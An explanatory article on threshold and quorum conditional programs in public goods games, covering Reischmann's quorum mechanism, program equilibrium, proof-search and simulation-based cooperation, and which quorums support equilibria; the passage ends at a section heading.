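# Threshold and quorum conditional programs in public goods games

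## What is a threshold program, and what problem does it address?

A threshold program is a computer program that contributes to a shared good on its player's behalf if and only if enough players contribute in total. Threshold programs are studied in program games, a branch of game theory in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs and then chooses its player's action. They address the free-rider problem, in which everyone in a group may want a good to exist but nobody has a reason to contribute to it.

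### The linear public goods game

Economists call a good public when it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everybody else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop a person who hasn't paid from using it. Street lighting is the usual example. A passer-by can see by a street lamp without using up any of its light, and the neighbours who paid for the lamp cannot switch it off only for people who did not.

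In the simplest model, each of *n* players holds one unit of money and either keeps it or contributes it. Write *z* = 1 for a player who contributes and *z* = 0 for one who does not. Reischmann (2015), in *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods*, gives each player the payoff

payoff = 1 − *z* + θ × (total contributions)

The first term, 1 − *z*, is what the player keeps, and the second is the player's benefit from the good. The marginal return, θ, is the amount each player, including the contributor, receives from one contributed unit. The formula shows both properties of a public good. Every player's payoff includes the same total, even if that player contributed nothing, and each player receives θ in full no matter how many others also receive it. The game is linear because each contributed unit adds the same amount.

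The free-rider problem appears when θ lies between 1/*n* and 1, because each contributed unit then returns more than one unit to the group but less than one to the person who gave it. Reischmann excludes values of 1 or more because a player who valued the good that highly would contribute without further incentive.

In a game with five players and θ = 0.4, each contributed unit costs its owner 1 and pays 0.4 to each of the five players, for a total of 2. Reischmann also uses this example.

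| Number of contributors | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each non-contributor | Sum over all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 9 |
| 5 | 2.0 | – | 10 |

If all five contribute, each ends with 2. If nobody does, each ends with 1. If only one defects, the defector ends with 2.6 and the four contributors end with 1.6 each.

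If *m* of the other four players contribute, a player gets 0.4 × (*m* + 1) by contributing and 1 + 0.4 × *m* by keeping the unit. Keeping it yields 0.6 more, regardless of *m*. In general the gain from keeping is 1 − θ, so for any θ below 1 not contributing is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the others do. Since this holds for all five players, the only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone) is for nobody to contribute. Each player then gets half of what they would get if everyone contributed. Promises do not help, because a player who has promised to contribute still gains 0.6 by keeping the unit.

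The argument holds *m* fixed by assuming that the other four players act the same way whether a player contributes or keeps. This is reasonable when people choose separately and without seeing one another's choices. No player then has any influence over another's contribution, as Reischmann (2015) notes in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*. If one player's withdrawal made the other four withdraw as well, that player would get 2 by contributing and 1 by keeping, so contributing would be the better choice. Programs that read one another can create this dependence in a game played only once.

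### Program games and program equilibrium

The standard formulation comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the text of the other players' programs as input and returns an action. The players then receive the payoffs that the original game assigns to those actions.

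A program equilibrium is a list of programs (*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ), one for each player, such that no player could get a higher payoff by replacing their own program while the others keep theirs. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, except that the players choose programs instead of actions. The definition also requires the programs to halt, because two programs that each wait for the other's answer may run forever and produce no actions or payoffs. Tennenholtz ensures that every program halts by using a programming language without loops.

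The idea is older than the name. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, trace it back through Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, and Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, to a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee. The best-known program in this line of work cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

```
if other_program == my_program:
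    contribute
else:
    keep
```

In a two-player public goods game with θ = 0.6 (θ must exceed one half for the group to gain), each player gets 1.2 if both contribute and 1 if neither does. A lone defector gets 1.6 and leaves the other player with 0.6, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If both players submit the program above, the two texts match and both contribute. If one player submits anything else, even a program that always contributes, the other player's program keeps its unit, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual contribution is an equilibrium outcome without repetition, courts or goodwill.

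Tennenholtz extends the construction to any number of players. Each program compares the text of every other program with its own, and if one differs, it plays whatever keeps that player's payoff as low as possible. In the five-player example, the worst the others can do to a deviator is contribute nothing. This leaves the deviator with 1, which is less than the 2 each player gets when all five contribute. It is therefore an equilibrium for all five players to submit the same program, which contributes if the other four programs are copies of it.

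This solution relies on programs being spelled identically. Cooper and colleagues call such equilibria "extremely fragile" because two communities that write slightly different versions of the same program will defect against each other, even though both meant to cooperate. The risk is larger with five players than with two, since a stray space in any one of the five files lowers everyone's payoff from 2 to 1. A rule for groups would work better if it depended on what the other programs do rather than on their exact text.

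Researchers study this setting because software agents and some institutions can inspect each other's rules. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give the examples of one software system reading another's source code and one company reading another's bylaws. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, study smart contracts, which are pieces of code on a blockchain that hold a deposit and that nobody can alter after launch. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) applies a related idea to governments. It proposes that each country submit a rule tying its own effort to the efforts of others, and that a common procedure then work out what each country owes.

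### Three conditional programs

A threshold program replaces the comparison of texts with a count of contributors. In outline:

```
threshold(t):
    k = number of other players who will contribute
    if k + 1 >= t:
        contribute
    else:
        keep

unanimity:
    threshold(n)

minimum_matching(cap):
    lowest = smallest contribution among the other players
    contribute the smaller of lowest and cap
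```

The quorum *t* is the total number of contributors, including the program's own player, that the program requires before it contributes. Some papers leave the player out of this count. In Reischmann's theoretical paper, a player offers to contribute "if at least k agents contribute in total", and Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, use the same form. Reischmann's experimental paper instead uses "at least k other agents", so a quorum of 4 corresponds to k = 3 there. In all three papers, players send their number to a central procedure instead of writing programs, but the condition is the same.

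The lowest and highest quorums produce unconditional behaviour. A program with a quorum of 1 always contributes, because its own player's contribution meets the quorum. A program with a quorum of *n* + 1 never contributes, because there are only *n* players.

A unanimity program sets the quorum at the whole group. Suppose all five players in the example submit one, and all five contribute, for 2 each. If one player switches to a program that always keeps its unit, each of the other four can count at most four contributors, including itself, which is one short of the quorum. They all keep their units, and the defector gets 1 instead of the 2.6 shown in the table, so it does worse than if it had contributed. However, a single player who refuses to contribute, for whatever reason, stops everyone else from contributing. A lower quorum can let the others contribute despite a refusal, but only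 some quorums also give them a reason to keep doing so.

Minimum-matching programs are for games in which players can contribute any part of their unit. Each program contributes as much as the lowest contributor among the others, up to a cap. If four players set their caps at 1 and the fifth at 0.5, the highest contribution consistent with all five programs is 0.5 each, and every player ends with 0.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.5. If the only choices are 0 and 1, a minimum-matching program with a cap of 1 is a unanimity program, because it contributes only when all the others do.

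Gudmundsson and Hougaard discuss the rule of matching the minimum mainly for weakest-link games, where each player wants to match the lowest investment but may not trust the others to invest much. In a public goods game, each player would rather give nothing, so the rule has to bind the player who uses it as well as reassure the others.

The first working line of the pseudocode is circular. To determine how many others will contribute, a program must determine what their programs will do, and those programs contain the same line. Rubinstein points out that, with two players, the rule "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C" (C for cooperate) does not determine a single action when the opponent follows it too. Similarly, five unanimity programs all have their conditions satisfied if everybody contributes, but also if nobody does. The payoffs above assume that the programs settle on the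 outcome with the most contributors, the one Reischmann's central procedure selects. Programs without such a procedure need another way to resolve the circularity.

### Thresholds in the program and thresholds in the good

Research on public goods also uses "threshold" to describe the good itself. *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analyses a good that the group gets in full if enough people make a fixed contribution, and otherwise does not get at all. A bridge is an example, since half a bridge carries no traffic. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) studies the version without refunds, in which contributors lose their money if too few others contribute.

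The two kinds of threshold give people different reasons to contribute. Suppose that five players, each with one unit, can build something that takes three units and is worth 1.2 to each of them. If exactly three contribute, each contributor gets 1.2 and each of the other two gets 2.2, the same as in the third-to-last row of the table for the linear game. If one of the three withdraws, the players build nothing, and the one who withdrew keeps one unit, for a payoff of 1 instead of 1.2. In the linear game, two units still produce 0.8 for everybody, so the player who withdraws gets 1.8.

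With the all-or-nothing good, each of the three contributors is already pivotal, so no program is needed to keep them contributing. Palfrey and Rosenthal find that the efficient number of contributors is an equilibrium with or without refunds. The players still have to coordinate on which three of them will contribute, and nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, because a single unit would be wasted.

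Threshold programs create the same cutoff in a game whose good does not have one. Suppose three players in the linear example submit programs with a quorum of 3, while the other two never contribute. If one of the three withdraws, the remaining two programs count only two contributors and stop contributing, so the payoff of the player who withdrew falls from 1.2 to 1. The good is still divisible, since two players who contributed unconditionally would produce 0.8 for everyone. The cutoff comes only from the programs, which don't contribute unless at least three players do.

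A threshold program also keeps its player's unit if there are too few contributors, whereas people who try to build a bridge and fail lose theirs unless there are refunds. Players choose their own quorums, which can differ. In a provision-point mechanism, a fundraising scheme that supplies the good only if contributions reach a stated total, someone must instead set the target in advance. Reischmann points out that an organiser who does not know how much people value the good may set the wrong target and receive no contributions.

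Authors do not always use the same words to distinguish a threshold in the players' rules from a threshold in the public good. In *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) simulate groups of five with a threshold in the players' rules, so that members contribute only if a given number of others are willing to. Yet they state that theirs "is not a threshold-type model". They are referring to the good, which has no threshold because each group multiplies whatever its members have put in and shares it equally, however few contributed.

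## How can a program tell how many others will contribute?

Because threshold programs count one another, their conditions alone may not determine who contributes. If five unanimity programs each contribute if and only if the other four do, either all of them or none of them could contribute. No outcome in between is possible, because any contributor would then count fewer than four others and its condition would not be met.

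A lower quorum does not help, because five programs with a quorum of 3 are also consistent with either everyone or nobody contributing. The problem affects conditional commitments of all kinds. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) presents its model as avoiding the "pitfalls and circularities" of such commitments, and *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* treats circularity as the main obstacle to its construction.

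### Three ways to recognise a contributing program

To count contributors, a program needs a test for which other programs to count. It can look for copies of its own text, read a quorum that each program declares in a standard format, or work out what each program will do.

Comparing texts avoids the circularity, because a program can compare two files without running either. For example, a program could contribute if at least three of the five files, including its own, have exactly the same text. As with the exact-copy program for two players, a difference in wording is enough to prevent cooperation, even between programs that behave identically:

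```
# program A
if k + 1 >= 5: contribute
else: keep

# program B
if k == 4: contribute
else: keep
```

Here *k* is the number of other programs that pass the test. With five players, *k* cannot exceed 4, so A and B are the same unanimity program written differently. Suppose four players submit A and one submits B. If the test is identical text, each copy of A finds three others and B finds none, so all five keep their units. If the test is a declared quorum, all five files declare a quorum of 5 and everyone contributes. If the test is the other programs' actions, everyone can also contribute, provided the programs have some way to settle on the better of the two consistent outcomes.

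The tests can also disagree in other ways. The table shows whether program A would count another player's program when the remaining three players contribute and their programs pass the test.

| Other player's program | Same text | Declared quorum | Actual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program B, declaring a quorum of 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Always contributes, declares nothing | no | no | yes |
| Declares a quorum of 3, always keeps | no | yes | no |

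*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) compares five programs for the two-player prisoner's dilemma. One cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and it ends in mutual defection with each of the other four. Those four base their choice on the opponent's action. Three of them search for proofs and one runs its opponent, but they all cooperate with one another.

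### Counting declared quorums

Reischmann resolves the circularity with a rule for declared quorums. Each player submits a number from 1 to *n* + 1. The rule finds the largest number *K* such that at least *K* players have a quorum of *K* or less, and those players contribute:

```
for K = n, n-1, ..., 0:
    if at least K players declared K or less:
        stop
every player who declared K or less contributes
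```

The loop always stops, since *K* = 0 passes the test even if nobody is willing to contribute. Two of Reischmann's examples show how the loop works with five players, where a player with a quorum of 6 never contributes.

| *K* | (3, 3, 3, 6, 6): players with quorum *K* or less | (4, 4, 3, 3, 6): players with quorum *K* or less |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3, too few | 4, too few |
| 4 | 3, too few | 4, enough |
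| 3 | 3, enough | – |

In the first example, players 1, 2 and 3 contribute, and each ends with 1.2. In the second, players 1 to 4 contribute, and each ends with 1.6. The two players who declared 3 there could not have reached their quorum alone. They contribute because the two players who declared 4 also contribute, and those two need them to reach their own quorum.

The rule requires at least *K* players, but at the largest *K* there are exactly *K*, because if there were more, *K* + 1 would also pass the test. No non-contributor has a quorum of exactly *K* + 1 either, because that player could then join and bring the total to *K* + 1, which would also pass. Each contributor's quorum is therefore met, and no non-contributor's quorum would be met even if that player joined, so the outcome is consistent with every threshold program.

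A program can also get the same answer by starting with all five players contributing, removing everyone whose quorum exceeds the number remaining, and repeating until no one else drops out. With quorums of (4, 4, 3, 3, 6), the fifth player drops out and the other four stay. With (2, 3, 4, 5, 6), the fifth player drops out first, which leaves too few for the player who declared 5. That player then drops out, which leaves too few for the player who declared 4, and so on until nobody remains. With (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), all five stay.

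This method assumes a trusted format, in which the declared number determines what the player does. Reischmann's mechanism meets this condition because the central procedure carries out the result. A free-form program, however, could declare a quorum of 3 but always keep its unit. If that program replaced one of the three contributors in the first example, the other two would still contribute. They would end with 0.8 each, and the player who submitted the program would end with 1.8.

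The players also need a common evaluator, which may be a central procedure or a single rule that every program applies. If three of five unanimity programs assumed the outcome with the most contributors and two assumed the outcome with the fewest, three players would contribute and get 1.2 each instead of 2.

*Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) suggests two ways to provide an evaluator. A regulator could run an institution, similar to a stock exchange, that collects the players' conditions and announces what each player owes. Alternatively, each country could pass a law that states its own condition and binds it to the common result. The paper compares the second approach to the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which US states commit to an electoral reform on condition that enough other states make similar commitments.

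### When a largest consistent outcome exists

Reischmann's rule selects the largest consistent outcome, the one with the highest contributions among those that satisfy every program's condition. Such an outcome exists whenever no program contributes less because others contribute more. Threshold programs have this property. So does a program that contributes if players 2 and 4 both do, even though its condition can't be expressed as a single number.

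A group is self-supporting if every member's condition holds when exactly that group contributes. The empty group is self-supporting because it has no members whose conditions could fail. If two groups are self-supporting, the combined group is too, because every member keeps the fellow contributors they had before and extra contributors never make a satisfied condition fail. Combining all the self-supporting groups therefore gives a single largest one.

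No player outside this largest group has their condition met, because adding such a player would make a larger self-supporting group. Every program is therefore satisfied when exactly this group contributes. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* proves the corresponding result for conditional commitment functions, which allow contributions of any size.

Without this property there may be no consistent outcome at all. Suppose that one of two players submits a program that copies the other player's action, and the other submits a program that does the opposite of the first player's action. Each of the four possible outcomes contradicts one of the programs:

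| Copying program | Opposing program | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| contributes | contributes | the opposing program should keep |
| contributes | keeps | the copying program should keep |
| keeps | contributes | the copying program should contribute |
| keeps | keeps | the opposing program should contribute |

If both players submit the opposing program, there are two consistent outcomes, each with one contributor, so neither is the largest. The outcome in which both players contribute is not consistent. Such conditions can arise naturally, since someone who wants a bridge built might offer to pay only if the others would otherwise fall short.

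When several outcomes are consistent, the evaluator could also select the one with the fewest contributors. It would start with nobody contributing, add every player whose quorum would be reached if that player joined, and repeat. With quorums of (3, 3, 3, 6, 6), nobody would join. With (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), all five would join one after another, but the first four would join even without the fifth. The fifth player could therefore switch to "never" and gain 0.6 without losing anyone else's contribution.

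The same is true of whoever joins last in any such sequence, so in the linear game this rule has no equilibrium in which anyone contributes. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* reaches the same conclusion for contributions of any size when players submit rules that rise in steps.

### Searching for proofs about other programs

Without a trusted format, a program can read the other players' code and search for a proof of what they will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced a two-player program called FairBot, which does this and cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. No general method can decide whether a statement has a proof, so a practical version searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. Critch and colleagues call this version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".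 It goes through possible texts in alphabetical order, checks whether each is a valid proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects if it finds none.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough. This is surprising because, to prove that the other program cooperates, each would apparently have to prove that the other finds a proof about it, which requires a proof about that proof, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95% guessed that they would defect.

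The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It says that if a proof system can prove that a statement *P* would be true if *P* had a proof, then the system can prove *P* itself. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate. It follows from the code that a proof of *P* would make both programs cooperate, so by Löb's theorem, *P* has a proof. The proof avoids the endless nesting by using a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem that limits proof length.

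*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a shorter argument for groups. It states the result for three programs that cooperate only as a whole group, which makes them close relatives of unanimity programs. Call the group trustworthy if a proof that everyone will contribute would guarantee that everyone does. Each program contributes if it finds a proof that the group is trustworthy. The argument then runs as follows, in words similar to those of *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*:

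1. If everyone contributes, the group is trustworthy, because the guarantee holds whatever anyone can prove.
2. A proof that everyone will contribute therefore extends to a proof that the group is trustworthy.
3. Programs that find a proof of trustworthiness contribute.
4. From steps 2 and 3, a proof that everyone will contribute would make everyone contribute. That is the definition of trustworthiness, so these steps have proved that the group is trustworthy.
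5. The programs find this proof, and everyone contributes.

The post counts about 6 lines of logic for this argument, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

Löb's theorem also works for lower quorums. Suppose each program contributes if it finds a proof that enough others will contribute to meet its quorum, and take the quorums (4, 4, 3, 3, 6) again. A proof that players 1 to 4 will all contribute would show each of their programs that its quorum will be met, so all four would contribute. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The fifth program does not contribute, because its quorum cannot be met and a sound proof system proves nothing false. If they search long enough, the programs therefore reach the same outcome as Reischmann's rule without a central procedure.

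The result depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. Critch and colleagues also study CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, because a proof of mutual defection sustains itself in the same way. Similarly, if five players with quorums of 2 or more submitted programs that contribute unless they can prove too few others will, nobody would contribute, even though these programs look more generous than ones that require proof before contributing.

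Proof search only works on code whose behaviour can be proved. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. If a program always contributes but its code is too complex to analyse within the length limit, a program that requires proof will not count it as a contributor. Searching through proofs alphabetically also takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, although Critch and colleagues point out that programs can finish almost at once if they try the right proof first.

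Computers can now write and check some proofs about programs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) state and check results about length-limited programs in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an automated Lean pipeline that writes proofs of cooperation between pairs of programs.

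Proving that a proof-searching program will *not* contribute requires the extra assumption that its proof system is consistent. One has to show that the program finds no proof, but an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that everyone contributes. The discussion below *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* reports that this assumption was needed even to prove that such a program defects against an opponent that always defects. A threshold program would face the same difficulty in trying to prove that the others would stop contributing if its own player withdrew.

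### Running the other programs

A program can predict what the other programs will do by running them. This simulation requires no proofs and works even if their code is unreadable. But if the programs all simulate one another, none may ever return an answer. Oesterheld describes a two-player program that avoids this problem by contributing immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its action. If two such programs play each other and ε is 0.1, the chain of simulations has an average length of 9. The last program in the chain contributes immediately, and every program before it copies that choice.

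With more players, the chain of simulations becomes a tree. If each of three programs contributes immediately with probability ε and otherwise runs both of the others, Cooper and colleagues calculate an average of 2(1 − ε) simulations at the first level, 4(1 − ε)² at the second, and so on. When ε is below one half, this average grows with each level, and the chance that a program ever halts is at most ε/(1 − ε), or one in nine when ε is 0.1.

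With five players, each program runs four others, and the chance of halting falls to about one in ten. To be sure of halting, the programs would have to contribute immediately at least three quarters of the time, so they would rarely check their conditions.

If each program runs only one other program, chosen at random, the tree of simulations doesn't branch. Cooper and colleagues show that this is enough to sustain cooperation in a three-player prisoner's dilemma if each program copies the action it observes and ε is at most one third. The same calculation for the five-player example gives a limit of about 0.29. A program that observes only one other player cannot tell whether three or four are contributing, so it cannot check whether there is a quorum. This method also fails in a game Cooper and colleagues construct, where a program must know who defected first to punish the right player.

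One solution for the general case gives every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program first counts how many numbers, *T*, come before the first one below ε. If *T* is 0, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on versions of the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Those runs have a smaller *T*, so each chain of nested runs ends after at most the original *T* levels.

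Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.07. The third number is the first below 0.1, so *T* is 2. Each program runs all five programs on the list that begins with 0.07, where they act immediately, and on the list that begins with 0.35, where their actions can depend on those immediate actions. It then chooses its own action based on both rounds.

The tree still contains so many repeated runs that the average running time is infinite when ε is small. But each version of the list has only five different runs, so a program can store their results and look them up instead of repeating the runs. Cooper and colleagues prove that the average running time is then finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, as long as the programs' decision rules are quick to compute.

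With quorums, this method has every program that is willing to contribute at all do so when *T* is 0. If the programs kept their units then, five unanimity programs would never start contributing. At any higher *T*, a willing program contributes if enough players contributed in the previous round. The rounds then repeat the process of elimination from Reischmann's rule. With quorums of (2, 3, 4, 5, 6), four players contribute when *T* is 0, three when it is 1, two when it is 2, one when it is 3 and none from 4 onwards. *T* is at least 4 about 66% of the time if ε is 0.1, and about 96% of the time if ε is 0.01. A smaller ε therefore brings the result closer to that of Reischmann's rule but requires longer simulations.

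A player who never contributes can benefit from the immediate contributions. If four players submit these unanimity programs and the fifth always keeps its unit, the four still contribute whenever *T* is 0. With ε at 0.1, the fifth player gets 2.6 one time in ten and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1.16, still well below the 2 it would get by contributing.

A defector would do better with a program that contributed in simulations but kept its unit in the real game. The shared list makes this hard because a program has access only to the numbers it receives and cannot determine whether others came before them. A program could also use private random numbers to act differently each time it runs, but Cooper and colleagues' programs detect when a simulated program reads its private numbers and can punish this.

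This all assumes that the programs can run one another and have access to shared random bits. If each program has only its own private list, the simulations still halt, because each program passes shortened versions of its list to the programs it runs. But the programs no longer all have the same *T*, and they detect a defection independently, so they may not punish it together. In some games this rules out cooperation that shared bits would make possible, but not in the linear public goods game, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove that private lists can sustain any combination of independently chosen strategies that gives every player more than the others could hold them to. In the five-player example, that includes contribution by all five.

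## Which thresholds make contributing an equilibrium?

Suppose everyone who contributes in the linear game has submitted a threshold program with the same quorum, *t*. The programs are in equilibrium only if exactly *t* players contribute and θ*t* is at least 1. The first condition makes every contributor pivotal, so if one withdraws, the others stop contributing. The second ensures that each contributor gets a payoff of at least 1, which is what it would get if nobody contributed. The proof below assumes that the programs settle on the largest consistent outcome.

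### Why every contributor must be pivotal

A player can deviate to any program, but Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that it is enough to check programs that ignore the other players. If a player could gain by switching to a complicated program that ends up keeping the player's unit, a program that always keeps it would do at least as well, because the other programs respond only to the player's action. With two actions, the only deviations to check are always keeping and always contributing.

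Suppose *m* players contribute, each using a program with a quorum of *t*, and the rest never contribute. Then *m* must be at least *t*, because otherwise the programs would not contribute.

1. Each contributor gets θ*m*.
2. If *m* is greater than *t*, a contributor who withdraws leaves at least *t* others, who carry on. The player who withdrew now gets 1 + θ(*m* − 1), which is 1 − θ more than before, so this is not an equilibrium.
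3. If *m* equals *t*, a withdrawal leaves the others one short of their quorum. They all stop, and the player who withdrew gets 1 instead of θ*t*. Withdrawing therefore brings no gain if θ*t* is at least 1.
4. A non-contributor who joins raises the total from *t* to *t* + 1 and changes nobody else's action. Its payoff goes from 1 + θ*t* to θ(*t* + 1), a loss of 1 − θ.

Steps 2 and 3 show that both conditions are necessary. Steps 3 and 4 show that they are also sufficient when the non-contributors' programs never contribute. In the five-player example with θ = 0.4, the possible cases are:

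| Quorum | Contributors | Payoff to a contributor | Payoff after withdrawing | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| 4 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | no |
| 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | no |
| 3 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | no |
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | no |

If all five players submit a quorum of 4 instead of 5, they still all contribute, but any one of them can withdraw and get 2.6 because the other four still meet the quorum. With the same quorum, contributing is an equilibrium when only four players submit it and the fifth never contributes, because if any of the four withdrew, the other three would not contribute.

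When players have different quorums, one player's withdrawal may stop only some of the other contributors. If it removes *r* contributions in total, including the player's own, the player saves 1 and loses θ*r*. Staying is at least as good as leaving if θ*r* is at least 1. In the example, this requires each withdrawal to remove at least three contributions.

Reischmann gives the quorums (5, 5, 5, 1, 1) as a case where all five players contribute, two of them unconditionally. If player 1 withdraws, players 2 and 3 stop but players 4 and 5 keep contributing, so player 1 gets 1.8 instead of 2. If player 4 withdraws, only player 5 does, and player 4 gets 1.4, so no player gains by withdrawing. With (5, 5, 1, 1, 1), however, if player 1 withdrew, only player 2 would stop, and player 1 would get 2.2. Full contribution can therefore be an equilibrium with two unconditional contributors in this group,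 but not with three.

A player can also undo an equilibrium without changing anyone's payoff at first. With quorums of (4, 4, 3, 3, 6), the first four players contribute and all of them are pivotal. If player 1 lowers its quorum to 3, the same four still contribute. But player 2 can now raise its payoff from 1.6 to 2.2 by withdrawing, because the other three contributors each have a quorum of 3 and will continue without it.

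Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from deviating alone. Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*, prove that under a unanimity commitment, no group can leave and make all its members better off. In the example, if some players leave and none of them contribute, each of them gets 1. If some of them do contribute, there are at most four contributors, who get at most 1.6 each. Either way, at least one member of the group gets less than 2.

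### The break-even quorum

The condition θ*t* ≥ 1 sets a lower limit on useful quorums. The break-even quorum is the smallest whole number that satisfies it, which is 1/θ rounded up. In the example, θ is 0.4 and 1/θ is 2.5, so the break-even quorum is 3.

Thomas Schelling defined a number close to the break-even quorum long before anyone studied program games. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling 1973) analyses choices between two actions when each person's payoff depends on how many others choose each one. For a prisoner's dilemma with many players, it defines *k* as the size of the smallest coalition whose members gain by cooperating when nobody else does. Members must be strictly better off, whereas the break-even quorum only requires that they be no worse off, so the two numbers differ when 1/θ is a whole number. With θ = 0.5, for instance, two contributors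 get exactly 1 each, so the break-even quorum is 2 but *k* is 3.

The effect of group size on the break-even quorum depends on the good. With a non-rival good such as street lighting, θ can stay at 0.4 as the group grows, so three contributors break even whether the group has five members or five hundred. If each contributed unit instead produces a fixed amount that the group divides equally, θ falls as the group grows. With a return of 2 per unit, θ is 2/*n* and at least half the group must contribute to break even, so a group of five needs three contributors and a group of a hundred needs fifty.

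The number of participants needed can even grow faster than the group. Schelling imagines a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once, where owners can agree to operate only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 must participate, so that they put out 30 vessels at a time and the other ten put out 10. With 120 owners, all must participate to stay within the limit.

Quorums below the break-even level are weakly dominated, meaning that some other program does at least as well whatever the others submit, and sometimes does better. To see why, compare quorums of 2 and 3 in the example:

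- If a player with a quorum of 2 would not contribute, a quorum of 3 gives the same outcome.
- If the player would contribute along with at least two others, a quorum of 3 again gives the same outcome.
- If the player would contribute along with exactly one other, it would get 0.8. With a quorum of 3 it keeps its unit and gets at least 1.

A quorum of 1 carries the same risk, plus the risk of contributing alone for 0.4. Reischmann notes that a quorum of 3 weakly dominates both.

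The argument does not extend to quorums above the break-even level. For example, neither a quorum of 3 nor a quorum of 4 dominates the other. If two of the other players have a quorum of 3 and the remaining two never contribute, a player gets 1.2 with a quorum of 3 but only 1 with a quorum of 4. If the first two instead contribute unconditionally, the player still gets 1.2 with a quorum of 3, but with a quorum of 4 it keeps its unit and gets 1.8.

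### Which outcomes can be equilibria?

Reischmann proves that the quorum mechanism has a Nash equilibrium in which a given group of players contributes and the rest don't if and only if no player would prefer that nobody contributed.

For the "if" part, take any outcome that leaves every player at least as well off as zero contributions would, and let *c* be its number of contributors. Give each contributor a quorum of *c* and let everyone else declare "never". A contributor can then change the outcome only to zero contributions, which wouldn't make it better off. A non-contributor can change the outcome only by adding its own unit, which lowers its payoff by 1 − θ.

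For the "only if" part, suppose a player prefers zero contributions to the current outcome. If that player switches to "never", it keeps its unit and may still benefit from others' contributions. It then does at least as well as with zero contributions, and so better than in the current outcome.

In the linear game, non-contributors never prefer the outcome with zero contributions, because they keep their unit in both cases. Only the contributors' payoffs matter, and these depend only on how many players contribute. The five players can produce 2⁵ = 32 outcomes:

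| Contributors | Number of outcomes | Payoff to each contributor | Possible in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | yes |
| 1 | 5 | 0.4 | no |
| 2 | 10 | 0.8 | no |
| 3 | 10 | 1.2 | yes |
| 4 | 5 | 1.6 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | 2.0 | yes |

There are 1 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 17 equilibrium outcomes. The theorem guarantees that some set of quorums supports each of them, but other quorums that lead to the same outcome may not be in equilibrium. For example, full contribution is stable when all five players have a quorum of 5 but not when they all have a quorum of 4. The theorem also does not determine which of the 17 outcomes will occur or, with three or four contributors, who keeps their unit.

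More sophisticated programs could not support any of the other 15 outcomes if the programs always produce some action. Any player can get at least 1 by always keeping its unit, whatever the other programs do, so an outcome that gives a player 0.4 or 0.8 cannot be an equilibrium.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard allow every possible kind of condition and find instead that any outcome of a game with four or more players can be an equilibrium, even one in which a single player contributes and gets 0.4. Their proof uses conditions that contradict one another as soon as anyone deviates. No consistent outcome then exists, and players in the model prefer any actual outcome to this. They call the construction "highly artificial". It cannot arise with threshold programs, because these always have a consistent outcome.

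### How a quorum makes a linear good resemble a bridge

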